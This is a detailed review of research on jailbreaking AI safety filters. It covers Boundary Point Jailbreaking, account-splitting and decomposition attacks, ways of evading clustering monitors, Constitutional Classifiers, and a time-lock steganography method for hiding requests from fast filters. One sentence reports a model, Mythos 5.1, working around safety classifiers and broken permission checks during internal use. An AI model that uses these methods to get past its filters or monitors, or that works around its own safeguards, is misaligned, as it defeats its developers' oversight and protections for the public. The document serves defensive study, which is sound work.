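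An attacker can try to copy a proprietary filter. In *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack*, Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model to imitate the safeguards of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3, for less than $85 in query fees. They report that the copies matched the originals' rules more than 92% of the time, but they measured this with multiple-choice questions about ethics. The copies were much worse than the originals at avoiding harmful answers to jailbreaks. Llama Guard gave ChatGPT's answers an average harm score of 0.025 and the copy's 0.201. They also didn't test whether jailbreaks developed on a copy would work on the original, which is what an attacker would most want to know.

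### Knowing which layer blocked the prompt

Companies often use several safeguards in sequence, such as an input filter, the model's own refusals and an output filter. An attacker who can tell which one blocked a prompt can work on them one at a time instead of having to defeat them all at once.

In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) measured how well the second approach works. The team, from the non-profit FAR.AI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, built a layered system from open models and set its filters to block 15% of harmless prompts, far more than most real services could accept. The best existing attack they tried never got a fully harmful answer to the requests in ClearHarm, which have no legitimate use.

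They then tested two new attackers. One could see which layer had blocked each attempt. It succeeded on 71% of the requests, after about 507 hours of computing on an H100, a high-end AI chip. The other could not see this and practised on a substitute system made from different models. It succeeded on 33% of the requests, with 15 chip-hours and only 40 queries per request to the real target.

The gap between 71% and 33% is only a rough measure of the value of hiding the layer, because the two attackers also used different methods. To save time, McKenzie and colleagues chose the second attacker's best candidates by testing them on the target's separate components, which an outsider usually can't do. They expect this attack to fail against output filters that check an answer while the model is still writing it.

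The leak also existed in commercial systems. McKenzie and colleagues found that the interface to Claude Opus 4 disclosed which component had blocked a query, and that an attacker could infer this for GPT-5 by comparing successive queries. Their advice to developers was:

- Make all refusals look alike, for instance by having the main model write the refusal when a filter blocks a prompt.
- Run every stage even after an early one has flagged the prompt, so that the delay reveals nothing.
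- Don't release the filters or close relatives of them, either as downloads or as separate moderation services.
- Train the filters on private data, so that they differ from the models an attacker might practise on.

The first two measures take little computing if the service blocks few prompts, but people whose harmless prompts it blocks will not learn why. Whatever form the refusal takes, an attacker can still learn one bit from each query by seeing whether an answer arrives.

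### An attack that needs only one bit

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, showed in February 2026 that this one bit can be enough. Its researchers developed Boundary Point Jailbreaking (BPJ), an automated attack that sees only whether the service flags each query. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) describes its use against two of the strongest filters in commercial use. One was Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, in which human testers had found only one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. The other was OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5.

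| | Constitutional Classifiers | GPT-5's input classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the version tested | 27 November 2025 | 6–7 November 2025 |
| Queries used to develop the attack | 660,000 | 800,000 |
| Cost of the queries | $330 | $210 |
| Average score without the attack | 0% | 0% |
| Average score with the attack | 25.5% | 75.6% |
| Average of the best score per question in 50 queries | 39.9% | 94.3% |

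The scores measure how many specific technical details the model's answers contained, on questions about biological misuse that were not used to develop the attack. With some further prompting, the average for Constitutional Classifiers rose to 68%. The averages leave out attempts that produced no answer, so they overstate what a single attempt would achieve. The questions also differed between the two systems, so the scores do not show which filter is stronger.

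Each query cost less than a tenth of a cent, but developing the attack took months of research, according to *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary for a general audience. The institute withheld its code, its attack strings and some details of the method. Even with the institute's help, a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack. Such work may become easier as AI agents get better at designing attacks, as they did in *Claudini* with published code.

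BPJ targeted only the filters. To get past the models' own refusals, the researchers used a simple jailbreak that people had already found. They worked on accounts that the companies would not ban, and acknowledge that so many flags would probably have led to bans on ordinary accounts. Both companies reproduced the attack before publication and have since developed measures against it.

Hiding the weights and scores did not stop the attack, but it forced the attacker to send hundreds of thousands of queries through the company's servers, whereas someone with the weights could have worked in private. Davies (2025) reported a similar contrast for safeguards in general in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's testing. His team needed 10 minutes to break one model and more than seven hours to break another released six months later. But the team broke every model it tested, and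 it saw much less progress in safeguards where attackers could change the weights.

After reproducing BPJ, Anthropic looked for ways to make each query less useful. Its early findings, which Davies and colleagues report without figures, suggest that probes on a model's activations may resist BPJ better than text classifiers. Choosing randomly between two similar classifiers for each query may also help, even if BPJ can defeat each one separately. This resembles the randomised image detector that Carlini and Wagner found hardest to evade. The attacker can't tell whether a changed verdict came from the new wording or the other classifier. The attacker could average out this uncertainty with more queries, so randomness probably lengthens the attack instead of preventing it.

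### Why systems without memory are vulnerable

Most filters judge each prompt or conversation on its own, so an attacker who fails can try again without the earlier attempts counting against them. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li measured how much retrying helps attackers against AI agents, using a benchmark of 21 scenarios. The attackers were language models that could read the agent's earlier replies, while the agent had no memory of previous rounds. Attacks succeeded 0–1% of the time on the first turn and 8.3–19.0% within 15 rounds.

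Some of this increase would occur even if the attackers learned nothing. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

With *p* = 1% and *k* = 15, the chance of at least one success is already 14%. The benchmark therefore shows that single-turn tests greatly understate the risk, but it doesn't show how much the attackers gained from the replies. Whether or not the replies helped, a service that records failed attempts can respond before the fifteenth.

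### Counting flags and closing accounts

The simplest response is to close accounts that trigger the filter too often. If an attack needs *N* queries, the filter flags a share *f* of them, and the company closes an account after *L* flags, the attacker needs about

*N* × *f* / *L* accounts.

Suppose the filter flags half of BPJ's 660,000 queries and the company closes each account after 100 flags. The attacker then needs 330,000 / 100 = 3,300 accounts. With a limit of 10 flags, the attacker needs 33,000.

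False positives restrict how low the limit can be. With a false positive rate of 0.05%, a person who sends 50 harmless prompts a day would take about 11 years to collect 100 flags. A business that sends 10,000 a day would collect that many in 20 days. The company could give large customers higher limits after checking who they are, but attackers would then have a reason to steal or imitate those accounts.

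This defence doesn't depend on keeping the rule secret. An attacker who knows the limit can stop using each account at 99 flags, but would still need more than 3,300 accounts. The protection therefore depends on the price of an account, which can be low. Reuters' *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025) reports that throwaway phone numbers for verifying fake accounts typically cost less than 30 US cents each, according to University of Cambridge researchers who track these prices for more than 500 social media and commercial platforms. At 30 cents each, phone numbers for 3,300 accounts would cost $990, which is three times as much as BPJ's queries but still affordable for many attackers. Also requiring a payment card or an identity document would make each account more expensive.

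Some organisations already run far more accounts than this. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude as training data for their own models. One network that resold access managed over 20,000 accounts at once and replaced any that Anthropic closed. An attacker might be able to rent accounts from such a network instead of creating them. But these accounts probably lasted longer than accounts that repeatedly ask about biological weapons would, because their prompts often looked harmless individually.

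Rate limits, which cap how many queries an account can send in a given time, slow an attack. At 1,000 queries a day, one account would need 660 days to send BPJ's 660,000 queries, but 100 accounts would need less than a week. Like bans, rate limits work only if new accounts are hard to get or the company can tell that the accounts belong to the same attacker.

### Monitoring many accounts together

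Davies and colleagues recommend batch-level monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across many queries or accounts. An automated search for a jailbreak sends thousands of similar prompts, and the similarity may be visible even if each prompt comes from a different account.

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor of this kind, designed to catch attackers who split a cyberattack into harmless-looking tasks and give them to AI agents on different accounts. It works in four steps.

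1. An ordinary monitor gives each new request a suspicion score.
2. The system computes an embedding of the request.
3. The system adds the request to the group of earlier requests, from all users, that it most resembles.
4. If the request is suspicious or the group has collected enough evidence, a language model reads the most suspicious examples together and decides whether they belong to an attack.

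The last step rarely runs, so about 99% of requests had almost no added delay. In simulated traffic with 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the monitor caught 65.8% of attacks and wrongly flagged 1.47% of harmless conversations, while an ordinary monitor caught 55% at the same false positive rate. With only ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the best setting caught 87.2%. Harmful conversations are much rarer on a real service, so the monitor would probably catch a smaller share of attacks there.

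Six red-teamers then attacked successive versions for two months, with full access to the monitor and 1,159 user identities. The monitor also caught repeated jailbreak attempts, because the red-teamers reused variants of the same prompt after switching identities. The red-teamers found weaknesses too, such as attacks that the system split across several groups, and Brown and colleagues changed the design in response.

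*Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this monitor against BPJ and PAIR, an older automated attack. Both attacks had access only to the defence's block or pass decisions. The table shows how often they got a forbidden request past the defence, across 35 requests.

| Defence and attacker | BPJ | PAIR |
|---|---|---|
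| Filter that judges each query alone | 77% | 80% |
| Group monitor added, attacker unaware of it | 0% | 9% |
| Group monitor added, attacker keeps queries in separate groups | 97% | 100% |
| Group monitor added, attacker gets the groups misjudged as harmless | 100% | 100% |

The monitor stopped nearly all attacks that weren't designed to evade it, but almost none that were. The adapted attacks succeeded more often than the original attacks had without the monitor, probably because the text that got them past the monitor also helped against the ordinary filter. Sabolić and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the defence let the request through, without checking the model's answer, so the true success rates may be lower.

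They also measured how much knowing the monitor's details helped the attacker. To keep its queries in separate groups, the attacker had to predict how the monitor would sort them. BPJ succeeded 97% of the time when the attacker used the same embedding model as the monitor, and 89% to 91% of the time with a different one. Keeping the embedding model secret therefore lowered the success rate by at most eight percentage points. Hiding the monitor's existence mattered much more in these tests, but a company can't count on attackers being unaware of a monitor now that researchers have publicly recommended them and published a design.

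The monitor also blocked 3.5% of harmless prompts, ten times as many as the filter alone. In a third adapted attack, the attacker raised the false positive rate by 5.2 percentage points, using only 250 queries (0.1% of all traffic) to make the monitor block whole topics that ordinary users were asking about. An attacker could use this to pressure a company into switching the monitor off.

These monitors grouped prompts only by their content, which attackers can change very easily. Real companies can also see payment details, internet addresses and query timing. Anthropic used such information to connect accounts in the campaigns against Claude, including some with shared payment methods and synchronised traffic. Anthropic's later post, *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), gives early evidence that new methods have cut the amount of data these campaigns collect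 by around 90% to 99%. Preventing distillation is a different problem from preventing jailbreaks, but the result suggests that companies can make large campaigns much less productive even when the people behind them can replace accounts.

If the company can't connect the accounts, its defence is much weaker. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, studied attackers who split a harmful task into permissible requests, send them from unconnected accounts and combine the answers elsewhere. They proved that if a defence may block only a small, fixed share of similar harmless requests, the attacker's chance of success approaches 100% as the number of retries grows. In their experiments, an attacker with a fixed strategy succeeded 47.2% of the time, while one who learned from blocks and passes succeeded 99.4%. They conclude that an effective defence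 needs more, such as a reliable way to link identities, a cost for creating new ones or control over how people use the answers.

### Attacks that send few suspicious queries

Limits on flags are weaker against an attacker who is willing to wait. If flags expire after a month, an attacker in the hypothetical example could use 275 accounts for a year instead of 3,300 at once. Queries spread out over time are also harder to group, because a monitor can't keep every old prompt forever. An attacker can also use stolen accounts, which come with real people's payment details and histories of normal use, so they don't look like a batch of new accounts with a common owner.

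Attackers who practise on a private copy of the filter could avoid account limits altogether. The second attacker in *STACK* sent the target only 40 queries per request, too few to reach a limit of 100 flags even if the system had flagged every one. Its 33% success rate was less than half that of the attacker who could see which layer had blocked a prompt, but many attackers would accept that to be much harder to detect. The company can't monitor practice on a private copy. It can only make that practice less useful, by using filters that differ from anything an attacker can download.

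An attacker also needs to run the search only once. A universal jailbreak, such as those BPJ found, works on many new questions, and anyone who obtains it can use it with a few queries from an ordinary account. The company therefore has to detect the search while it is running or recognise the jailbreak when people start using it.

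## Constitutional Classifiers: a published design with private weights

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are one of the two filters that Boundary Point Jailbreaking (BPJ) defeated. Anthropic published the method behind them in early 2025 but kept the weights and thresholds private. They are the best-documented filter in commercial use, and people who knew at least the outline of the design have spent thousands of hours trying to get past them.

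### From written rules to a trained filter

Anthropic's researchers first write a constitution, a list in plain English of what the filter should block and what it should allow. The example constitution for chemical weapons in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) prohibits help with acquiring, producing or spreading certain toxic chemicals. It allows school chemistry, questions about household products and everything unrelated to chemistry. It even allows requests about counterfeiting money, so that the classifier learns to recognise only one kind of danger.

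The constitution then guides the training.

1. A language model without safety training writes requests on the topics in the constitution, along with harmful and harmless answers.
2. Software translates and paraphrases these texts and rewrites some of them in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. For some versions, a language model also invents new attacks to add to the training data.
4. Anthropic fine-tunes two language models on the results and on a stock of ordinary harmless text. One becomes an input classifier and the other an output classifier.

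After each token the model writes, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off if the estimate passes the threshold. An attacker who hides a prompt's purpose must therefore still get the answer past this classifier. The attacker might ask the model to answer in a secret code, so Anthropic trains the input classifier to block attempts to set one up.

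Sharma and colleagues published the example constitution and the instructions sent to the input classifier with each prompt, but withheld some other details for security. An attacker can follow the published method to train a substitute classifier, as Carlini and Wagner did with image detectors. But Anthropic builds its classifiers from Claude models, whose weights it doesn't release, so the attacker would have to start from a different model. The substitute might then make different mistakes from the original and be less useful for practicing attacks.

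### What the testers of 2025 knew

Anthropic first tested a prototype in a private bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. Then, from 3 to 10 February 2025, it invited the public to attack a system limited to chemical weapons. Participants in both tests tried to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to every question on a list.

| | Private bounty | Public demonstration |
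|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active | 339 |
| Estimated effort | 3,242 to 7,417 hours | About 3,700 hours |
| Questions | 10, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 8, on chemical weapons |
| Information about the design | A description of the system's architecture | The published paper |
| Feedback | Which answers were detailed enough, followed by one more try | An automatic grade for submitted answers |
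| Universal jailbreaks found | 0 | 1 |

Participants in both tests could learn how the filter worked and send it as many prompts as they had time for, but they didn't have its weights. Neither test included a comparison group that knew nothing about the design, so the results don't show how much knowing the design helped.

The prototype in the bounty was too strict for real use. It refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which left attackers a much smaller range of harmless text to imitate. None of the 113 reports submitted contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. The most successful reports mostly reworded the questions so vaguely that the answers would have been less useful for making a weapon.

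Sharma and colleagues also replayed a sample of the bounty's prompts to see what each part of the system contributed. With only the model's own safety training, 14% succeeded. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%.

A later version was much less strict. In a test on 10,000 machine-generated jailbreaks, 4.4% succeeded, compared with 86% without the classifiers. The later version raised the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations by only 0.38 percentage points, but it wrongly flagged 26% of a set of very difficult chemistry questions and 1.5% of an easier set. People who work in a sensitive field are therefore likely to encounter far more false alarms than users overall.

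In the public demonstration, nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) points out two ways the test was easier than a real attack. The grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker could find out only by following the instructions in it. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas on a real service it could investigate suspicious users and fix weaknesses. However, real attackers can take longer than a week.

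### Gaps between separate filters

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack, found in further testing, that exploited the division of work between the two classifiers. Some attackers split a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces, spread them through a longer text and had the model reassemble them. Others got the model to disguise its answer, for example by replacing the names of chemicals with everyday words.

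If *x* is the prompt and *y* is the answer, two separate classifiers let an exchange through when

*s*_in(*x*) < *τ*_in **and** *s*_out(*y*) < *τ*_out.

If the model's answer refers to chemicals as food flavourings, it may look like a recipe when read on its own. Only the prompt reveals what the words stand for, and the output classifier doesn't receive the prompt. It therefore can't reliably block the answer without also blocking real recipes, and more training would not help.

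An exchange classifier gives the prompt and answer a single score, *s*(*x*, *y*). To answer a disguised request, the model has to work out the disguise from the prompt, and a classifier that reads the same prompt can in principle do so too. Scoring the prompt and answer together also helps against split requests, because the danger often becomes visible once the model starts combining the pieces.

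Disguises also make the model less accurate. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two of these attacks on difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other. An attacker without expertise would have trouble spotting the extra mistakes. But the large difference between the two results suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

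Cunningham and colleagues built the exchange classifier without a new training method. They used their standard input classifier and had it keep reading as the model wrote its answer. This used about 50% more computation than the old pair of classifiers, in which the output classifier was a smaller model.

### A cheap probe and a stronger second stage

To reduce the computation needed, Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller classifier in front of the larger one. The smaller classifier screened every exchange and sent about 10% of them to the larger one, which decided whether to block them. Together with other improvements, this reduced computation by a factor of 5.4 compared with the exchange classifier alone.

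In the final version, which they tested on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the smaller classifier with a linear probe. They estimated that, for one open model, such a probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for even a small separate classifier.

Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe must score every token, and a harmful answer may begin with several harmless sentences. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave most weight in training to the tokens the probe scored as most likely to be harmful, so that it could give a harmless opening a low score. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens to keep a single odd word from triggering a block.

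When the probe's score passes a first threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange, and the system combines the two raw scores:

*z*_final = 0.55 × *z*_probe + 0.45 × *z*_classifier.

The probe and the classifier worked better together than either did alone because they tended to make different mistakes, whereas two text classifiers made more similar ones.

An attacker can avoid the second stage by keeping the probe's score low, as with any low-compute first stage that clears prompts. Anthropic reduces this risk by setting the first threshold low. In a month of real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, roughly 110 times as many as the system finally flagged for blocking.

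In its summary of this work, Anthropic argues that a model's internal activations are much harder for attackers to manipulate than its final output. This is plausible for attackers who can only send queries. But attackers with white-box access have repeatedly produced jailbreaks that evade probes, so the protection probably depends heavily on keeping the weights private.

### How much the vulnerability counts show

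Cunningham and colleagues ran bug bounties on all four versions. They counted a high-risk vulnerability when an attack got answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries | Share of real traffic blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
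| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find, and no universal jailbreak. Four of the 13 vulnerabilities in the old system were universal, meaning that testers could use them to get answers to all eight questions with at least half the normal detail. The exchange classifier had one universal vulnerability, which took 100 hours to find.

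The counts are too small to rank the newer systems. If the final system had the same vulnerability rate as the two-stage one, testers would have found 1.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 queries, and one or none about 48% of the time. Even at the old system's rate, they would have found one or none about 12% of the time.

The evidence that exchange classifiers improve on separate ones is somewhat better. The three newer systems together had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the old rate. If the true rates were equal, chance would produce a gap this large in favour of the newer systems about one time in 20. This calculation overstates the strength of the evidence because it treats every query as an independent attempt, although testers refine the same attack over many queries. The bounties also differed in their rewards, questions and protected models.

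In the bounty on the two-stage system, no single jailbreak drew answers to all the questions that were as detailed as an unprotected model's. But according to a footnote in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, expert red-teamers working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for that system, with substantial effort and automated tools. Bounty participants may therefore miss attacks that better-equipped experts can find, so the lack of a universal jailbreak in the final system's bounty doesn't show that none existed. BPJ, which also relied on automation, used more than three times as many queries as the final system received in its whole bounty.

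The share of traffic blocked has clearly fallen to a practical level. Anthropic reports that the final system blocks 0.05%, an 87% drop from the 0.38% reported in 2025. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the old design, it blocked only 0.073%, so most of the drop probably came from better training and tuning rather than the new architecture.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a disputed jailbreak led the US government to restrict a commercial AI model. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version of the same model that had fewer safeguards and was meant for a small group of trusted organisations. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the underlying model as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 therefore had classifiers for cybersecurity as well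 as biology. When they blocked a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead.

Anthropic also gave the classifiers a large safety margin by deliberately blocking many requests that were probably harmless. An attacker who got slightly past the threshold would reach only those requests, and would need a stronger jailbreak to get dangerous help. But ordinary users noticed the blocking. Up to 5% of sessions switched to the older model, according to SecurityWeek. Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, praised the model but called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch" (Fortune, 2026).

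The tests before launch gave mixed evidence. ITPro reported that, according to Anthropic, a bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours and outside testing organisations had found none either. But *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, cites Anthropic's own documentation for the model, which says that the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it within days to longer tasks carried out by AI agents. Anthropic maintained that the institute had not found a universal jailbreak.

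Shortly after the launch, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got around Fable 5's safeguards. Pliny posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives, along with what was supposedly the model's system prompt. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that some of the answers did not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. It also said that Pliny had persuaded the model to continue despite its own refusals, which does not disable the separate classifiers. Revealing the system prompt would not disable them either, and Anthropic publishes its system prompts anyway.

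0DIN, a bug-bounty company with a commercial interest in such findings, said 11 jailbreaks already in its catalogue worked on Fable 5 within hours of release. The number alone doesn't show how many got past the classifiers on the most dangerous subjects.

Researchers at Amazon found the jailbreak that led to the suspension. It got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After the government learned of their report, the Commerce Department issued an export control directive on 12 June that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

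The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. The government said that a "highly credible trusted partner" had reported it. According to CNAS, the government acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern. Anthropic had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and said that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. On 26 June, CNAS still described the severity as contested.

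Anthropic later reported that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. This is the most specific public evidence about the severity, but it comes from the company whose product the government had restricted. It also covers only what Amazon's researchers obtained, and another user might have got more from the same technique.

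Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that the government lifted the controls on 30 June and access began to return the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic said that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

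The episode gives a rough idea of how quickly a company can replace part of a filter when it has strong reasons to hurry. The new classifier was ready within 18 days of the directive, which is fast for a machine-learning system but far slower than changing a cipher key. The episode is weaker evidence about the risks of publishing a design, because Anthropic's account doesn't describe what Amazon's researchers knew about the classifiers.

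### Later changes and models

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a list of the cybersecurity tasks that its classifiers are meant to block and allow. For example, they should allow debugging and block all work on malware except the analysis of existing malware. They should also block penetration testing, in which security professionals attack a system with its owner's permission, until Anthropic has better ways to give access only to people it can trust. The list does not include how the classifiers recognise a disguised request.

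Anthropic also adjusted the biology classifier to block far fewer harmless requests. In September 2026, Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical jailbreak of the next version, Fable 5.1. "Critical" is the highest of five levels on Anthropic's own severity scale, so the report does not rule out less serious jailbreaks. The same document describes rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 itself worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks during internal use at Anthropic. A company that relies on filters may therefore also need to consider what the protected model knows about the filters.

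### Comparing companies' safeguards

Most of the evidence on Constitutional Classifiers comes from Anthropic. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, July 2026) reports an independent comparison of four companies' models. FAR.AI's researchers broke known jailbreaks down into basic techniques and built software that recombined them automatically. They sent several hundred thousand prompts to the models and estimated how much an attacker using the software would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as a method that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one domain, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

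| Model | Company | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | More than $14,000 (none found) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | More than $14,000 (none found) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | Less than $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | $58 for a jailbreak covering every domain tested, or $24 for cyberattacks alone |

Small differences in the tests cannot explain so large a gap between the strongest and weakest models. But the $14,000 figure applies only to an attacker who uses this particular software and makes little effort to improve on it. FAR.AI's researchers say an expert could probably find many more jailbreaks, and that for some models expertise increased the number of universal ones roughly tenfold. According to CNAS, the UK AI Security Institute had needed only six hours in April 2026 to find a universal jailbreak for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.5.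 BPJ's queries against Constitutional Classifiers had also cost far less than $14,000, not counting the research behind the attack.

The leaderboard mostly tests safeguards against attackers who know many general techniques but have not designed an attack against the particular defence. It tests each company's safeguards as a whole, including the model's own refusals, so it can't show how much of Fable 5's strength comes from its classifiers.

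FAR.AI's researchers add that the methods needed to fix the weaker models are already public and in use at other companies. If so, the developers of the weaker models could have learned about better defences. Both of the stronger models came from companies that had published outlines of layered filters. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, cite OpenAI's descriptions of a system in which a fast classifier identifies sensitive topics and sends them to a check that uses more compute.

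This shows that a company can describe its general approach and still have safeguards that resist a broad set of known attacks, but not that publishing made those safeguards stronger. Google had also published research on probes for Gemini, yet Gemini 3.1 Pro did poorly. FAR.AI's researchers attribute the strongest results to more than a year of steady investment in layered defences. Much of that work goes into preparing training data, tuning and repeated testing, which another company would still have to do after reading the published design.

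## What can be guaranteed whatever the attacker knows

A filter's test results depend on who attacks it and how hard they try, but a proof can cover every attacker of a stated kind, including one who has the filter's code and weights. Researchers have proved that some filters must fail and that others must catch certain attacks. Researchers have also used ordinary software to limit what an AI system can do, so that some actions stay blocked no matter how an attacker words a prompt.

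### A proof that fast filters can fail

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that some language models can't be protected by any input filter that uses much less computing than the model does. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are quick to make but take a set amount of computing to solve.

The best-known kind uses repeated squaring. The maker picks two large prime numbers *p* and *q*, multiplies them to get *n*, and asks for

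*r*^(2ᵗ) mod *n*.

This means squaring *r* *t* times, dividing by *n* after each step and keeping only the remainder. Cryptographers believe that anyone who doesn't know *p* and *q* has to do all *t* squarings one after another, and that using more computers doesn't help. The maker, who knows *p* and *q*, has a shortcut that stays fast even when *t* is in the billions. For example, if *p* = 7 and *q* = 11, then *n* = 77, and squaring 2 ten times gives the remainders 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The maker instead multiplies *p* − 1 by *q* − 1 to get 60, divides 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by 60 to get a remainder of 4, and calculates the solution as 2⁴ = 16.

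In the proof, an attacker uses such a puzzle to hide a forbidden request inside an innocent-looking prompt.

1. The attacker makes a puzzle and encrypts the request, using the puzzle's solution as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like a string of random bits.
2. The attacker has a small language model write an ordinary prompt. Such a model normally picks each word at random, according to its probabilities, but here the string of bits makes the choices. If two words are equally likely to come next, for example, a 0 selects one and a 1 selects the other.
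3. The target model works back from the words to the bits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it.

A filter can recover the bits too, but it doesn't have time to solve the puzzle. Without the solution, it can't tell the bits from random ones, so the prompt looks like any other that the small model might have written. A filter that blocked such prompts would have to block harmless ones about as often.

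The theorem applies to any source of innocent prompts that is varied enough to hide a message in. For each such source, there is an attacker and a target model for which no filter much faster than the model can tell the attacker's prompts from innocent ones, because the filter would have to break a good cipher. The same attack works against all of these filters, so the attacker doesn't need to know which one is in use, and keeping it secret doesn't help the operator.

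### What the proof leaves open

The target model in the proof has a built-in procedure for finding and solving hidden puzzles, which Ball and colleagues acknowledge is contrived. They prove that such models can exist, but not that any company's model is one, and they don't establish how common undetectable prompts are for ordinary models. They argue that weaknesses which looked artificial in theory have often led to real attacks. One example is a flaw in programs on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network that people had considered an unlikely special case until thieves used it in 2016 to steal more than $60 million.

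Jailbreaks written in a cipher that the filter can't read are a simpler version of this attack. An operator can train the filter to read that cipher, but the theorem shows that this kind of repair can't always work for a fast filter.

The theorem doesn't cover filters that can compute as much as the model. Ball and colleagues argue that an operator with such a filter could use it in place of the untrusted model, and would also need a way to make the filter trustworthy. But an operator might still want both the filter and the model, since a model trained only to judge requests could be easier to make reliable than one trained to answer them.

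The theorem doesn't cover probes on the model's activations either, because a probe can use the results of the model's own computation, including the decrypted request. This supports the case for probes but doesn't show that they work, and attackers with white-box access have evaded many of them.

Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for output filters, even ones that use more computation than the model. It applies when the harm in an answer is hard to recognise, for instance because the answer contains a hidden message that does damage only once decoded. The theorem does not imply that a filter would miss plain instructions for making a weapon.

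### Forbidden answers from permitted parts

Attackers can also get around filters without cryptography. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) describes an attacker who asks for the harmless parts of a forbidden answer in separate conversations and then combines them. Its example is ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The individual functions of ransomware, such as encrypting a file, also appear in ordinary software. A filter that judges each conversation separately can't block requests for these functions without also blocking legitimate programmers, however well it is trained.

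An output filter on its own guarantees little, even in the most extreme case, where it allows the model only two different answers. The attacker can let one answer stand for 0 and the other for 1, and ask for the forbidden text one bit at a time. At eight bits per character, a text of 1,000 characters would take 8,000 questions. This works only if the model can report single bits accurately and no input filter blocks the questions.

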